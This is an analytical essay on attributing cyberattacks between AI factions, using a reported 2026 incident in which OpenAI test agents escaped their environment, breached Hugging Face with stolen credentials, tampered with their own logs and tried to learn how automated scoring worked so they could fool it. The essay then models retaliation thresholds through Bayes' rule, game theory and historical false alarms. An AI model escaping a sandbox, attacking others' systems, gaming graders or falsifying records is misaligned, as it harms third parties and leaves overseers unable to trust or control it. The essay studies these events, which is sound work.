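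The accounts and machines used in the attack also belonged to other people. The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. They launched much of the attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. An investigator who followed the traffic back from Hugging Face would therefore have reached Modal's customer before OpenAI.

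Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a technical timeline in which Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while fighting off the intrusion. The company used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face relied heavily on AI for this work, using language models to go through the attack log in hours instead of days. But the first models it tried refused to handle real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

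### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI learned about the intrusion from the announcement, like everyone else. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this enquiry under 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but the company's later report gives the 17th.)

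Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of security test, but still had no reason to connect it to Hugging Face. The activity that set off the alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face; the agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators examined an account at an outside file-storage service where the agents had stored stolen data and tools. They found credentials for Hugging Face there and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It also told OpenAI that it had come across the same storage account and the hostname of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day.

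None of these clues would have been conclusive by itself. The agents had found some of the credentials they used on the public internet, where another thief could have found them. A criminal who had hacked OpenAI and attacked others from its server would have left the same hostname, and in that case OpenAI would have been a victim. The storage account linked the cases more firmly, because OpenAI could tell from its own files that its agents had used the account.

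OpenAI and Hugging Face each had evidence about the same attack campaign that the other lacked. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that their first public accounts described quite different attacks. OpenAI wrote about agents that escaped from a test and used stolen credentials, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers.

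If Hugging Face had acted on the hostname alone, it would have named the right company but might well have misjudged that company's intent. Hugging Face's logs contained some evidence about intent. Adrien Carreira, one of its engineers, told Forlini that the agents used a setting that only simulates the result whenever they made a destructive request to a cloud service. Hugging Face's chief executive also said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted maliciously.

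The agents' motive took longer to establish. Hugging Face initially thought they wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR later obtained around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

METR also found that agents had altered some of their own records. B could therefore give A its agents' logs in good faith, and the logs might still be wrong. METR's investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

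### Why an honest denial proves little

Nobody had accused OpenAI of being behind the attack, so it never denied it. If somebody had asked on 17 July, it would probably have said no and believed it. A guilty party's denial may be a lie, but it can also be sincere if a company or AI faction has lost track of its agents.

B's denial may be only weak evidence that its agents are innocent. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's agents attacked it. If they did not, B will certainly deny it. If they did, A thinks there is still an 80% chance of a denial, because B may not know or may not admit it. Under Bayes' rule, a denial lowers the probability that B's agents did it from 60% to 0.48 / 0.88, or about 55%. An admission would be much more informative, because an innocent party rarely has a reason to make one.

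OpenAI was genuinely unaware, but it had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June another alert led staff to agents using the test environment to explore the network, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package server they used to install software. It repaired the flaw they had exploited and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the company thought it had fixed the problem.

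Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises OpenAI's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A victim could reasonably hold B responsible for this sort of negligence, but the appropriate response would differ from the response to a deliberate attack.

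Hugging Face mentioned two kinds of model, but neither was the right one. The attack came mainly from a company's unreleased model, which was running in a test with its safeguards off and had not been told to attack anyone. Hugging Face avoided a false conclusion by saying that it did not know. A more confident victim could have reached one, because a victim can only assign probability to explanations it has thought of.

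A can become too confident that B ordered an attack if it overlooks the possibility that B's agents acted without orders. Suppose A considers only two explanations, that B ordered the attack or that criminals did it, and thinks they are equally likely. It then finds evidence of hundreds of cooperating agents, which it thinks is ten times as likely if B ordered the attack. A would become 91% sure that B ordered it. Now suppose A had started with three equally likely explanations, the third being that B's agents acted without orders, and had realised that this would leave the same evidence as an ordered attack. The same evidence would then make A only 48% sure that B gave the order.

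Nine days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's. That is quick for attribution, and luck played a part, because OpenAI started looking after an alert about something else. In the earlier example, where A loses a data centre every three days, A would have lost three of its remaining four in that time.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and both were willing to share their findings with each other. Two rival factions would have more reason to keep their evidence secret. The damage was limited. The agents had read five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

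The Hugging Face incident is evidence of how hard attribution can be. It does not show that AI systems or their owners would start a conflict over a mistake, because Hugging Face accused no rival company or foreign state and nobody retaliated. Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, argues that the same attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

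## How sure a victim must be before striking back

Hugging Face never had to decide whether to retaliate, but A in the example does. An attack by B, an accident or a trick by C could each explain A's evidence. Whether A should strike back depends on how likely B is to be guilty and how much A would lose by striking an innocent B.

### What one clue tells A

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose A considers only three of the five possible causes. Before examining its servers, A assigns a 50% chance to an accident, 30% to an attack by B and 20% to an attack by C posing as B. Statisticians call such starting probabilities priors. A could base them on how often data centres fail, how B has behaved and what C would gain from a conflict between A and B.

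A then finds B's usual intrusion tool on the servers. A thinks it had a 60% chance of finding the tool if B attacked, since B might have used a different one or cleaned up afterwards. After an accident, the chance would be only 5%, because B's agents would rarely have left the tool on a shared network for innocent reasons. If C attacked in B's name, the chance is again 60%, because C can obtain the tool too. Under Bayes' rule, A multiplies each prior by the matching chance of finding the tool, then divides each result by the sum of the three products, 0.325.

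| Explanation | Prior | Chance of finding the tool | Product | Probability after the find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B attacked | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 55% |
| Accident | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 8% |
| C attacked in B's name | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 37% |

The tool makes an accident unlikely, but it raises the probability of C's guilt in the same proportion as that of B's.

If A never thinks of C, it divides 0.180 by 0.205, the sum of the two remaining products, and concludes that the probability of B's guilt is 88%.

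People who investigate AI agents can make the same kind of mistake. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) mentions a study in which poisoned entries in the agents' shared memory looked like misalignment, a fault in the model's aims. An investigator who did not consider tampering would have blamed the model.

### Why more of the same evidence does not help

Suppose A also finds that the intruder worked the same hours as B's agents, and suppose this clue has the same three likelihoods as the tool. The probability of B's guilt then rises from 55% to 59.6%. A third such clue would raise it to just under 60%, and no number of them could raise it above 60%.

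The limit exists because the evidence can be copied. Each clue multiplies the figures for B and C by the same number, so B remains one and a half times as likely as C. The clues can only rule out an accident, and once they have, the probability that B is responsible is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. If A had overlooked C, the second clue would have raised its confidence in B from 88% to 99%, so investigating further would have made its error worse.

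C also chooses which clues to leave, and may leave more than B would. If C would plant the tool 90% of the time, B is only 47% likely to be guilty after the victim finds it, and a second clue of this kind lowers that to 40%. A very complete set of clues can therefore be a reason to doubt B's guilt, as Kaspersky's researchers found with the copied header in Olympic Destroyer.

A needs evidence that C would have trouble producing, such as an intercepted order from B's leaders. Suppose A thinks it had a 50% chance of finding such an order if B attacked and a 10% chance otherwise. Combined with the tool's result, finding the order would make B 86% likely to be guilty.

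### The retaliation threshold

Let p be the probability that B is guilty, G what A gains by striking a guilty B, and L what A loses by striking an innocent one. G might include stopping an attack in progress or discouraging the next one. L includes the new enemy that A makes, while the real culprit remains free. The expected value of striking is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

If doing nothing is worth zero, A should strike only when this is positive, which means

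p > L / (G + L).

This is the retaliation threshold. If the loss from striking an innocent B is four times the gain from striking a guilty B, then L = 4G and the threshold is 4/5, or 80%.

At 55%, A should hold back, but if it overlooks C, it believes the figure is 88% and strikes. With G = 10 and L = 40, it expects to gain about 4 from the strike, whereas if it had included C, it would have expected to lose about 12. Leaving out one hypothesis can therefore reverse A's decision, even if all its other figures are right.

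The same formula shows when copyable evidence could justify a strike. Such evidence can raise A's confidence that B attacked toward a limit of B's prior divided by the sum of B's and C's priors. That limit exceeds the threshold only if B's prior is more than L/G times C's. With L = 4G, A must have considered B more than four times as likely as C before seeing any evidence. In the example, B was only one and a half times as likely.

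Governments sometimes hold back when they are unsure who attacked them. In the early 2000s, hackers stole flight-planning software and other sensitive data from American military networks in a campaign known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone or another state using Chinese machines. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), this uncertainty explains why the United States did not retaliate.

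A high threshold for retaliation protects the innocent but lets more of the guilty escape. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) compares the choice to a medical test, which can miss a disease or find one in a healthy patient. It models a four-member alliance that retaliates if at least two members vote to. The alliance retaliated after about 92% of real attacks, on average, across 13 sets of assumptions about the members' judgement. A could similarly ask several AI models to vote. But if they were copies of one model, they might all overlook C, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

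### When waiting is expensive

The threshold is 80% only if A loses nothing by holding back. Suppose instead that a guilty B would do another 30 in damage to A unless A struck. Call this damage W. Holding back is then worth −p × W instead of zero, and the threshold falls to L / (G + L + W). With G = 10, L = 40 and W = 30, the threshold is 50%, so A's 55% confidence would be enough for a strike.

Damage that C might do does not belong in W. If C is the attacker, it can continue whether or not A strikes B.

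A can often do better by investigating first than by striking at once or doing nothing. If an inquiry would establish whether B was guilty and A could still strike afterwards, A would lose W while it waited but would strike B only if B was guilty. Striking immediately then makes sense only if p is greater than L / (L + W), which is 57%. A's p is 55%, slightly below that threshold, so A should investigate.

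This argument fails if A can't strike after the inquiry. In the earlier example, A loses its last data centre after twelve days and the inquiry takes fourteen. By waiting, A would give up the gain from striking a guilty B, and the threshold would return to 50%. Backup systems that let A strike later would therefore make waiting safer for A, even if they didn't improve its evidence.

The risk that a frightened but innocent B will strike first can lower the threshold further. If A expects to lose 20 from this risk when B is innocent, the net loss from wrongly striking B falls from 40 to 20, and the threshold drops to 20/60, or 33%. If A expects to lose the full 40, the threshold is zero, and A would attack regardless of the evidence.

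### How attackers respond to the victim's doubts

The calculation so far has treated B's readiness to attack as fixed, but B and C may attack more often if they expect to escape punishment. Baliga and colleagues model this with one victim and any number of potential attackers.

1. Chance gives at most one of the attackers an opportunity. That attacker knows how much it would gain, which the victim does not, and decides whether to attack.
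2. The victim receives a signal. It may see nothing unusual, or it may see evidence that points more or less clearly to one of the attackers.
3. The victim decides whom to strike, if anyone.

A victim can react to a false alarm, blame the wrong attacker, or miss a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts for the damage from Stuxnet.

The victim's rule for striking is the same as A's. Baliga and colleagues let the victim gain y from striking anyone, guilty or not, and lose 1 if the strike is mistaken. So G is y, L is 1 − y, and the victim strikes if the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − y.

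A potential attacker has to consider how much an attack would raise its risk of being struck. If A would strike B 70% of the time after an attack by B, and 60% of the time when nobody had attacked, attacking adds only ten percentage points to B's risk. If a strike would do B 100 units of harm, the threat deters B only from attacks that would gain it less than 10 units. If A often strikes parties that haven't attacked it, those parties have less reason to refrain from attacking.

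An aggressive party also makes attacking less risky for everyone else, because it draws suspicion away from them. Suppose A suffers an attack that either B or C could have carried out. If B and C usually attack equally often, each is 50% likely to be guilty. If B starts attacking three times as often as C, B's probability of guilt rises to 75% and C's falls to 25%. C can now attack with less risk, so it attacks more often too.

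This does not lead to ever more attacks, because suspicion depends on how often each party attacks compared with the others. If B and C both doubled their attacks, neither would look less suspicious than before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

They also ask whom an attacker would imitate if it could disguise its attacks. All else being equal, it would choose a party that is aggressive, easy to imitate, easy to detect and easy to identify. A party that is easy to identify makes a better disguise because evidence against it is more convincing. If B is notorious and its agents leave distinctive traces, A should give the C hypothesis a higher prior. The imitator in this model only wants to escape punishment, so a provocateur that wants a war would have to make a different calculation.

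### When better attribution leads to more attacks

In the model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence. Fewer false alarms help because the victim can trust its evidence more. Detecting more attacks helps if the victim identifies the new ones correctly, or if its ability to detect attacks is independent of its ability to identify attackers. The victim is also better off missing an attack completely than detecting it and blaming the wrong party, because misleading evidence makes it doubt its accurate evidence too.

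Other improvements can backfire. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers. Such signs appear in 75% of real attacks and 25% of the time when there is none. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25% of the time, which leaves the United States exactly 50% sure when it sees the signs. If North Korea attacked more often, the United States would retaliate every time it saw them.

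American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. It appears in a quarter of real attacks, while another half show only the suspicious servers. If the analysts see the servers without the code, they have more reason to suspect a false alarm than before, because a real attack might have contained the code. The server evidence used to be three times as likely after an attack as without one, but servers without the code are only twice as likely. North Korea can therefore attack 33% of the time before this evidence makes the United States 50% sure that North Korea is responsible.

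In another invented example, Iran is the victim, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran strikes back only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but evidence against Saudi Arabia is always correct. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia and stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks have always appeared to come from Israel, so the increase in Saudi attacks makes evidence against Israel too weak to act on as well. Iran therefore never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

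An AI faction could make the same mistake by installing sensors that detected far more intrusions but could not identify who was behind them. The harm arises because attackers know how good the victim's evidence is. A could only benefit from improving its attribution in secret.

### Committing to a response in advance

A victim may want to commit to retaliating before any attack happens. Once an attack is over, retaliation can no longer prevent it, so A considers only G and L. If A can commit in advance, it can also count the attacks that its commitment will prevent. Baliga and colleagues find that all attackers attack less when the victim can commit in this way.

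The best promise does not make retaliation more likely after every signal. In one example, a victim that can't commit to a response in advance strikes back half the time after either ambiguous or strong evidence. If it can commit, it strikes back three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms, so retaliating after them is more often a mistake.

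Baliga and colleagues criticise a proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. The equivalent for A would be to punish B for any attack from B's servers. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that other parties could exploit a policy of massive retaliation by getting their attacks blamed on someone else. C could trigger A's retaliation against B just by attacking from B's servers.

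An AI faction might find it easier than a government to bind itself, for example by handing retaliation to a program it could not override. Other factions would still need to know that the program existed and what would trigger it. C could then use the same information B relied on to avoid retaliation to provoke it instead.

In the model, giving the victim a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence. An unsure victim may use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used the stronger one, so attackers have less to fear.

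That result is a poor guide for A, because no one in the model can strike back after suffering retaliation. If A wrongly struck B, B might retaliate and the conflict could spread. Baliga and colleagues recognise this limit, and they also point out that a second attribution error could stop the spread, since B might not be able to tell who had struck it.

### Whether A should advertise its strength

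A could try to deter attacks by announcing how hard it can hit back. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, study such announcements in a model with one attacker and one victim. The victim knows whether its ability to retaliate is strong or weak but can't prove it, because an attacker that saw a cyberweapon at work could repair the flaw it exploits. The victim is unsure whether an attack took place, but if one did, it knows who was responsible.

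Welburn and colleagues call the gain from a correct strike r and the loss from a mistaken one w. The victim strikes if the probability of an attack is greater than w / (r + w), which is the same retaliation threshold as before.

They find that the attacker sometimes attacks in every equilibrium. If it never attacked, every alarm would be false, and the victim would have no reason to retaliate. The attacker could then attack without facing retaliation. A victim that retaliates only when the evidence justifies doing so must therefore expect some attacks.

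The victim also can't always tell the truth about its strength, because if the attacker believed every announcement, a weak victim could gain by claiming to be strong. Partly truthful announcements can still make an attack less likely. In one numerical example, a strong victim always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does, and the probability of an attack is 71.5%, compared with 77.2% in an equilibrium where the attacker ignores the announcements.

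With other numbers, the victim gains by encouraging attacks. Announcements raise the probability of an attack from 26% to 73% but slightly lower the victim's expected loss, from 0.260 to 0.249. When attacks are common, the victim rarely retaliates by mistake, and more of the attacks come when it is strong. The final version of the paper, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), retains this result. Anyone who depended on the systems under attack would presumably prefer the equilibrium with fewer attacks.

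### Would the results hold for AI factions?

In both models, the victim has a complete list of suspects. A may not have one, since anyone with enough computers could run a capable AI model in secret. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and can't be sure it knows who else is nearby. In one example, the agent has found a neighbour that will keep attacking it. If nobody else is involved, the agent can expect to last 2.63 of the next three steps if it strikes, and 1.91 if it neither strikes nor cooperates.

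An unseen third party could change this by punishing A for striking or helping it if it holds back. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice in expectation, whatever else A believes about third parties, only if A puts the chance that one of them will act at 44.5% or less. With 200 later steps instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9%. It is that low because third parties might help; if they can only do harm, the limit is 47.4%. Above the limit, striking may still be right, but A can't justify it from what it knows about B alone.

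In the models, the victim also never benefits from striking an innocent party. This assumption is doubtful for competing AI factions. If A and B both want the same computing power, A may gain from weakening B whatever B has done. Suppose this advantage is worth 20 to A. With G = 10 and L = 40, and no cost of waiting, the threshold falls from 80% to 40%. A would then strike if it were 55% sure that B was responsible, and could call the attack retaliation even if it attacked mainly for its own advantage.

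G and L may also change quickly. A fast-growing faction may be much more dangerous to strike next month than today. A may also have little idea how B would react. Generous and colleagues expect AI to complicate states' red lines, the actions they will not tolerate, depending on how much their armed forces rely on it. If A thinks L equals G when L is really four times as large, A will strike when it is just over 50% sure instead of 80%.

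Retaliation may not deter an AI system. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AI agents do not. It replies that an agent can have goals without feeling anything, in the sense that its behaviour tends to bring about particular results. On this view, a penalty could deter an agent if the agent could foresee that the penalty would make those results harder to achieve.

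The penalty would also have to reach whoever made the decision. OpenAI had not ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a threat against the company could have led it to supervise them better but would not necessarily have influenced the agents. A faction with many copies of itself might lose little from a strike on one data centre. In both cases G is smaller than A might think, so the threshold should be higher. If G is 5 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 80% to 89%.

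Finally, A's probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that of all the suspects it considers 80% likely to be guilty, about 80% are. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested the calibration of models that extracted facts from reports on cyberattacks. When the models named the attackers' campaign, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average. Additional training on the task increased the gap to 48 points. Newer models may do better.

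It would be hard to find out whether they do. An AI system that learned from past attributions would also learn any mistakes that successful false flags had left in the record, and tests based on the same record would not reveal them. With a threshold of 80%, A accepts that up to one in five of its strikes may hit an innocent party. If it is right only 60% of the time when it is 88% sure, the true figure is two in five.

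## Accidents and human actions mistaken for attacks

Before A looked at its servers, it gave an accident a 50% chance. In practice, somebody has to think of an accident before they can estimate its probability, often within minutes and while expecting an attack. American and Soviet officers faced false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and in 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of an intrusion that teenagers had carried out. Nobody struck back in these cases, but what prevented retaliation differed and might not protect an AI faction.

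### A solar storm that looked like jamming

In May 1967, three American radar sites in Alaska, Greenland and northern England scanned the polar skies for Soviet missiles and could give about 15 minutes' warning. On 23 May, strong interference hit the radars, and the military mistook it for jamming. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) reports that commanders regarded full-scale jamming of such radars as a potential act of war.

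The interference came from the Sun. A flare had produced the largest solar radio burst recorded in the twentieth century, and the burst covered the radars' frequency. All three sites had the setting Sun in view. Separate faults at three sites so far apart would have been very unlikely, so anyone who did not think of the Sun had some reason to suspect an enemy.

Knipp and colleagues believe that bombers got into position to take off but stayed on the ground. Earth Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* reports that at least a few crews scrambled to their planes, though no detailed accounts of each base exist. Had the bombers taken off, it would have been hard to call them back. Crews had orders to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall, and the storm that caused the false alarm was also disrupting the radio links that would have carried a recall.

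Weather forecasters corrected the mistake. In 1965 the US Air Force had set up a solar forecasting centre with one forecaster and one observer. By 1967 its staff worked around the clock in the same mountain complex as the air defence commanders. They used reports from solar observatories to convince the commanders that the Sun was the likely cause. According to National Geographic, this took about ten minutes.

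The forecasters succeeded because they knew of an explanation that others had overlooked and worked close enough to the commanders to tell them in time. The explanation was not new, since radar operators had already mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming in the Second World War.

It is hard to say how close the United States came to launching its bombers. The evidence comes partly from the memories of people who were there and from tributes to the forecasters' late commander, while an official account mentions only a "near incident". The same confusion was still possible in July 2002, when a radar site reported "multiple inbounds" around the time of a solar flare, but by then forecasters were warning the military about such events.

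### Five missiles on a screen

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a bunker that received satellite warnings of nuclear attack. The bunker received a warning of one American missile, and then of four more. Relations with the United States were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people aboard.

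Petrov was supposed to alert his superiors to an attack. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) draws on interviews in which Petrov said he decided the warning was false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellite system and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. He could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles would have landed. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch.

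Bayes' rule shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose a real attack had a 1% chance of starting with about five missiles, and a false alarm had a 50% chance of showing about that many. Even if Petrov had thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely beforehand, a warning of five missiles would have lowered the probability of an attack to about 2%.

This reasoning works only when a false alarm looks different from a real attack. In 1979 computer errors at several American headquarters produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles, much closer to what a real attack would have looked like. To recognize the error, the staff needed sensors that did not share the fault. The United States prepared its bombers for launch before radar and satellite reports showed that there were no missiles.

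People can also recognize a false alarm by considering motive. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up reflections from the rising moon and indicated a large Soviet strike. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, so an attack made little sense.

The decision not to report the alarm as an attack depended heavily on who was on duty. Petrov told the BBC he believed any of his fellow officers would have reported it as one.

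### Teenagers in the Pentagon's computers

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 American military computer systems. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was refusing to let weapons inspectors into some sites. Officials named the investigation Solar Sunrise and came to suspect Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023).

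They had three main clues. The intrusions coincided with the military build-up, they systematically targeted military systems, and some of the traffic passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, he told President Clinton that they might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

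After about three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel who had guided them.

The clues had never been strong evidence against Iraq. Hackers often go through other people's machines to hide their location, so the use of Emirnet revealed little about where the attack began. The timing would have made almost any intrusion that month look Iraqi. The attack seemed well organised partly because it hit so many bases, but many of the machines ran the same flawed operating system, so the intruders could break into them by repeating a single technique.

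Investigators corrected the error by following the intruders' route from machine to machine. Harvard University handed over records, and a private individual whose computer the intruders had used stopped it from deleting old logs. The tracing took time, partly because the law restricted what investigators could collect. FBI agents then raided two homes and caught one of the teenagers during an intrusion.

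Officials also kept other explanations open. The Independent's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* listed mischievous teenagers alongside Saddam Hussein, Hamas and North Korea. Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reported that officials had found no evidence that the intruders meant to disrupt the Gulf deployment. The government had reason to be cautious, because a military exercise the year before had shown that attributing cyberattacks was very difficult, according to slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

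In Solar Sunrise, the intrusions were real but suspicion fell on the wrong culprit. The timing was dangerous because a military intervention in Iraq already seemed imminent. The United States had other reasons to intervene, so a false suspicion would not have had to justify the decision by itself. But the intruders had reached only unclassified systems, and officials could take three weeks to investigate, which A in the earlier example could not do.

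### A failed training run

AI developers could face a similar problem when they train a large model. Training can take months and use thousands of chips, and it may fail because of broken hardware, corrupt data or a coding mistake. A rival could also have caused the failure.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will use sabotage to restrain one another. It argues that a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, must assume that its rivals will disable the project before it is complete, for example by using hackers or insiders. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. It argues that the threat of sabotage could stabilise relations without long treaty negotiations, because states would only have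 to recognise the situation they were in.

The more states rely on sabotage, the more suspicious an ordinary failure becomes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 training runs fail by themselves and sabotage ruins another two. If sabotage leaves no trace, the chance that a given failure was sabotage is 2/22, or 9%. If rivals begin to sabotage one another routinely and ruin 30 runs instead of two, the chance rises to 30/50, or 60%, even though the failed run looks the same.

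A state that is 60% sure it was attacked might be ready to strike back, since the retaliation threshold can fall to 50% when waiting would do serious harm. But if three rivals were equally likely to be responsible, the chance that any one of them did it would be only 20%. The danger of striking by mistake is greatest when the state has one obvious enemy, as the United States did in Iraq in 1998.

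Victims can also mistake attacks for accidents, as when Iran blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts. This helps a saboteur that only wants to delay a project, but not one that wants to deter the next project, because a victim that blames an accident has no reason to expect sabotage next time. A state that wanted to deter its rivals would therefore have to make at least some of its sabotage recognisable, which could provoke retaliation.

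*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that such an arrangement would remain stable. Rivals would need to see clearly into one another's AI projects and be able to sabotage them. According to the paper, both conditions probably hold while the most advanced models need many thousands of chips, but this could change. This objection concerns what a saboteur can see, but the victim also needs to see what went wrong in its own project, and it would not necessarily learn that from a clear view of a rival's data centres.

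An AI developer could do what the Air Force did and put engineers who know how training fails next to the people who decide how to respond. These engineers could also point out when several failures might share a cause. Suppose each of three data centres has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on the same day only once in a million days, so a triple failure would look like a coordinated attack. But if the sites shared software and a bad update disabled all of them once in a thousand days, an accidental triple failure would be about a thousand times more likely.

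Petrov's reasoning would be less useful for judging whether a failure was sabotage. He could dismiss a warning of five missiles because a real nuclear attack would have been much larger, but a saboteur may want the damage to be small and look like bad luck. A minor, puzzling failure therefore does little to rule out sabotage.

A developer can test some explanations for a failed training run by repeating part of it on other machines from a saved copy of the model. If the run fails at the same point, a fault in the original machines probably didn't cause the failure. The code or the data may be at fault, but the developer can't tell from this test whether somebody tampered with them or made a mistake.

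### How one mistake can keep a conflict going

In all three historical cases, somebody found the error before anyone retaliated. If A retaliates before anyone finds the error, B may retaliate in turn, and A will then have real evidence that B is hostile. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between parties with partly opposed interests, shows how long the retaliation can last.

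In each round, A and B choose at the same time whether to cooperate, which here means leaving the other alone, or to attack. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose both players follow a strategy called tit for tat, in which they start by cooperating and then copy the other's previous move. If nobody makes an error, they cooperate forever and average 3 points a round. Now suppose each player occasionally does the opposite of what it intended, which game theorists call noise.

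| What happens in a round | A's points | B's points | Next round, if nobody errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | Both cooperate |
| Only B attacks | 0 | 5 | Only A attacks |
| Only A attacks | 5 | 0 | Only B attacks |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 | Both attack |

If B attacks by accident, A attacks in the next round while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They then take turns attacking until one of them makes another error. That error is equally likely to restore peace or to make both attack at once, and once both are attacking, only another error can stop them. Over a long game, the four outcomes therefore occur equally often, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4, or 2.25 points a round.

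With an error rate of 1% for each player, an error occurs about every 50 rounds, and after an error that ends full cooperation, the players take about 150 rounds on average to restore it. Making errors rarer does not raise the long-run average. Feuds start less often but last longer, because the players need another error to end one.

Similar problems arise between people. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner played strict tit for tat, copying the other player's previous moves. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites an earlier result by Nowak and Sigmund that in simulations where strategies compete over many generations, tit for tat is not the final winner once players can make random errors.

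### Forgiveness and contrition

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three ways to deal with such errors. A generous player follows tit for tat but sometimes forgives an attack. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own accidental attack without hitting back. A player using the Pavlov strategy changes its choice whenever its last payoff was low.

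Forgiveness can end a feud, but if A forgives too often, B can gain by attacking. The payoffs determine how often A can forgive before this happens. Suppose that A forgives each attack with probability g, and that B considers attacking once and then cooperating again.

1. By attacking, B gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2.
2. In the next round, A retaliates with probability 1 − g. B, which is cooperating again, then gets 0 instead of 3.
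3. B therefore expects to lose 3 × (1 − g) from A's response.
4. The attack does not pay if 3 × (1 − g) is at least 2, which means that g can be at most 1/3.

If B instead attacked in every round, it would average 5g + 1 × (1 − g), or 1 + 4g. That is no more than the 3 points it gets from cooperation as long as g is at most 1/2. The one-third limit is lower, so it is the most forgiveness A can offer without letting B gain from some kind of attack. The calculation assumes that errors are rare and that B cares about the next round as much as this one.

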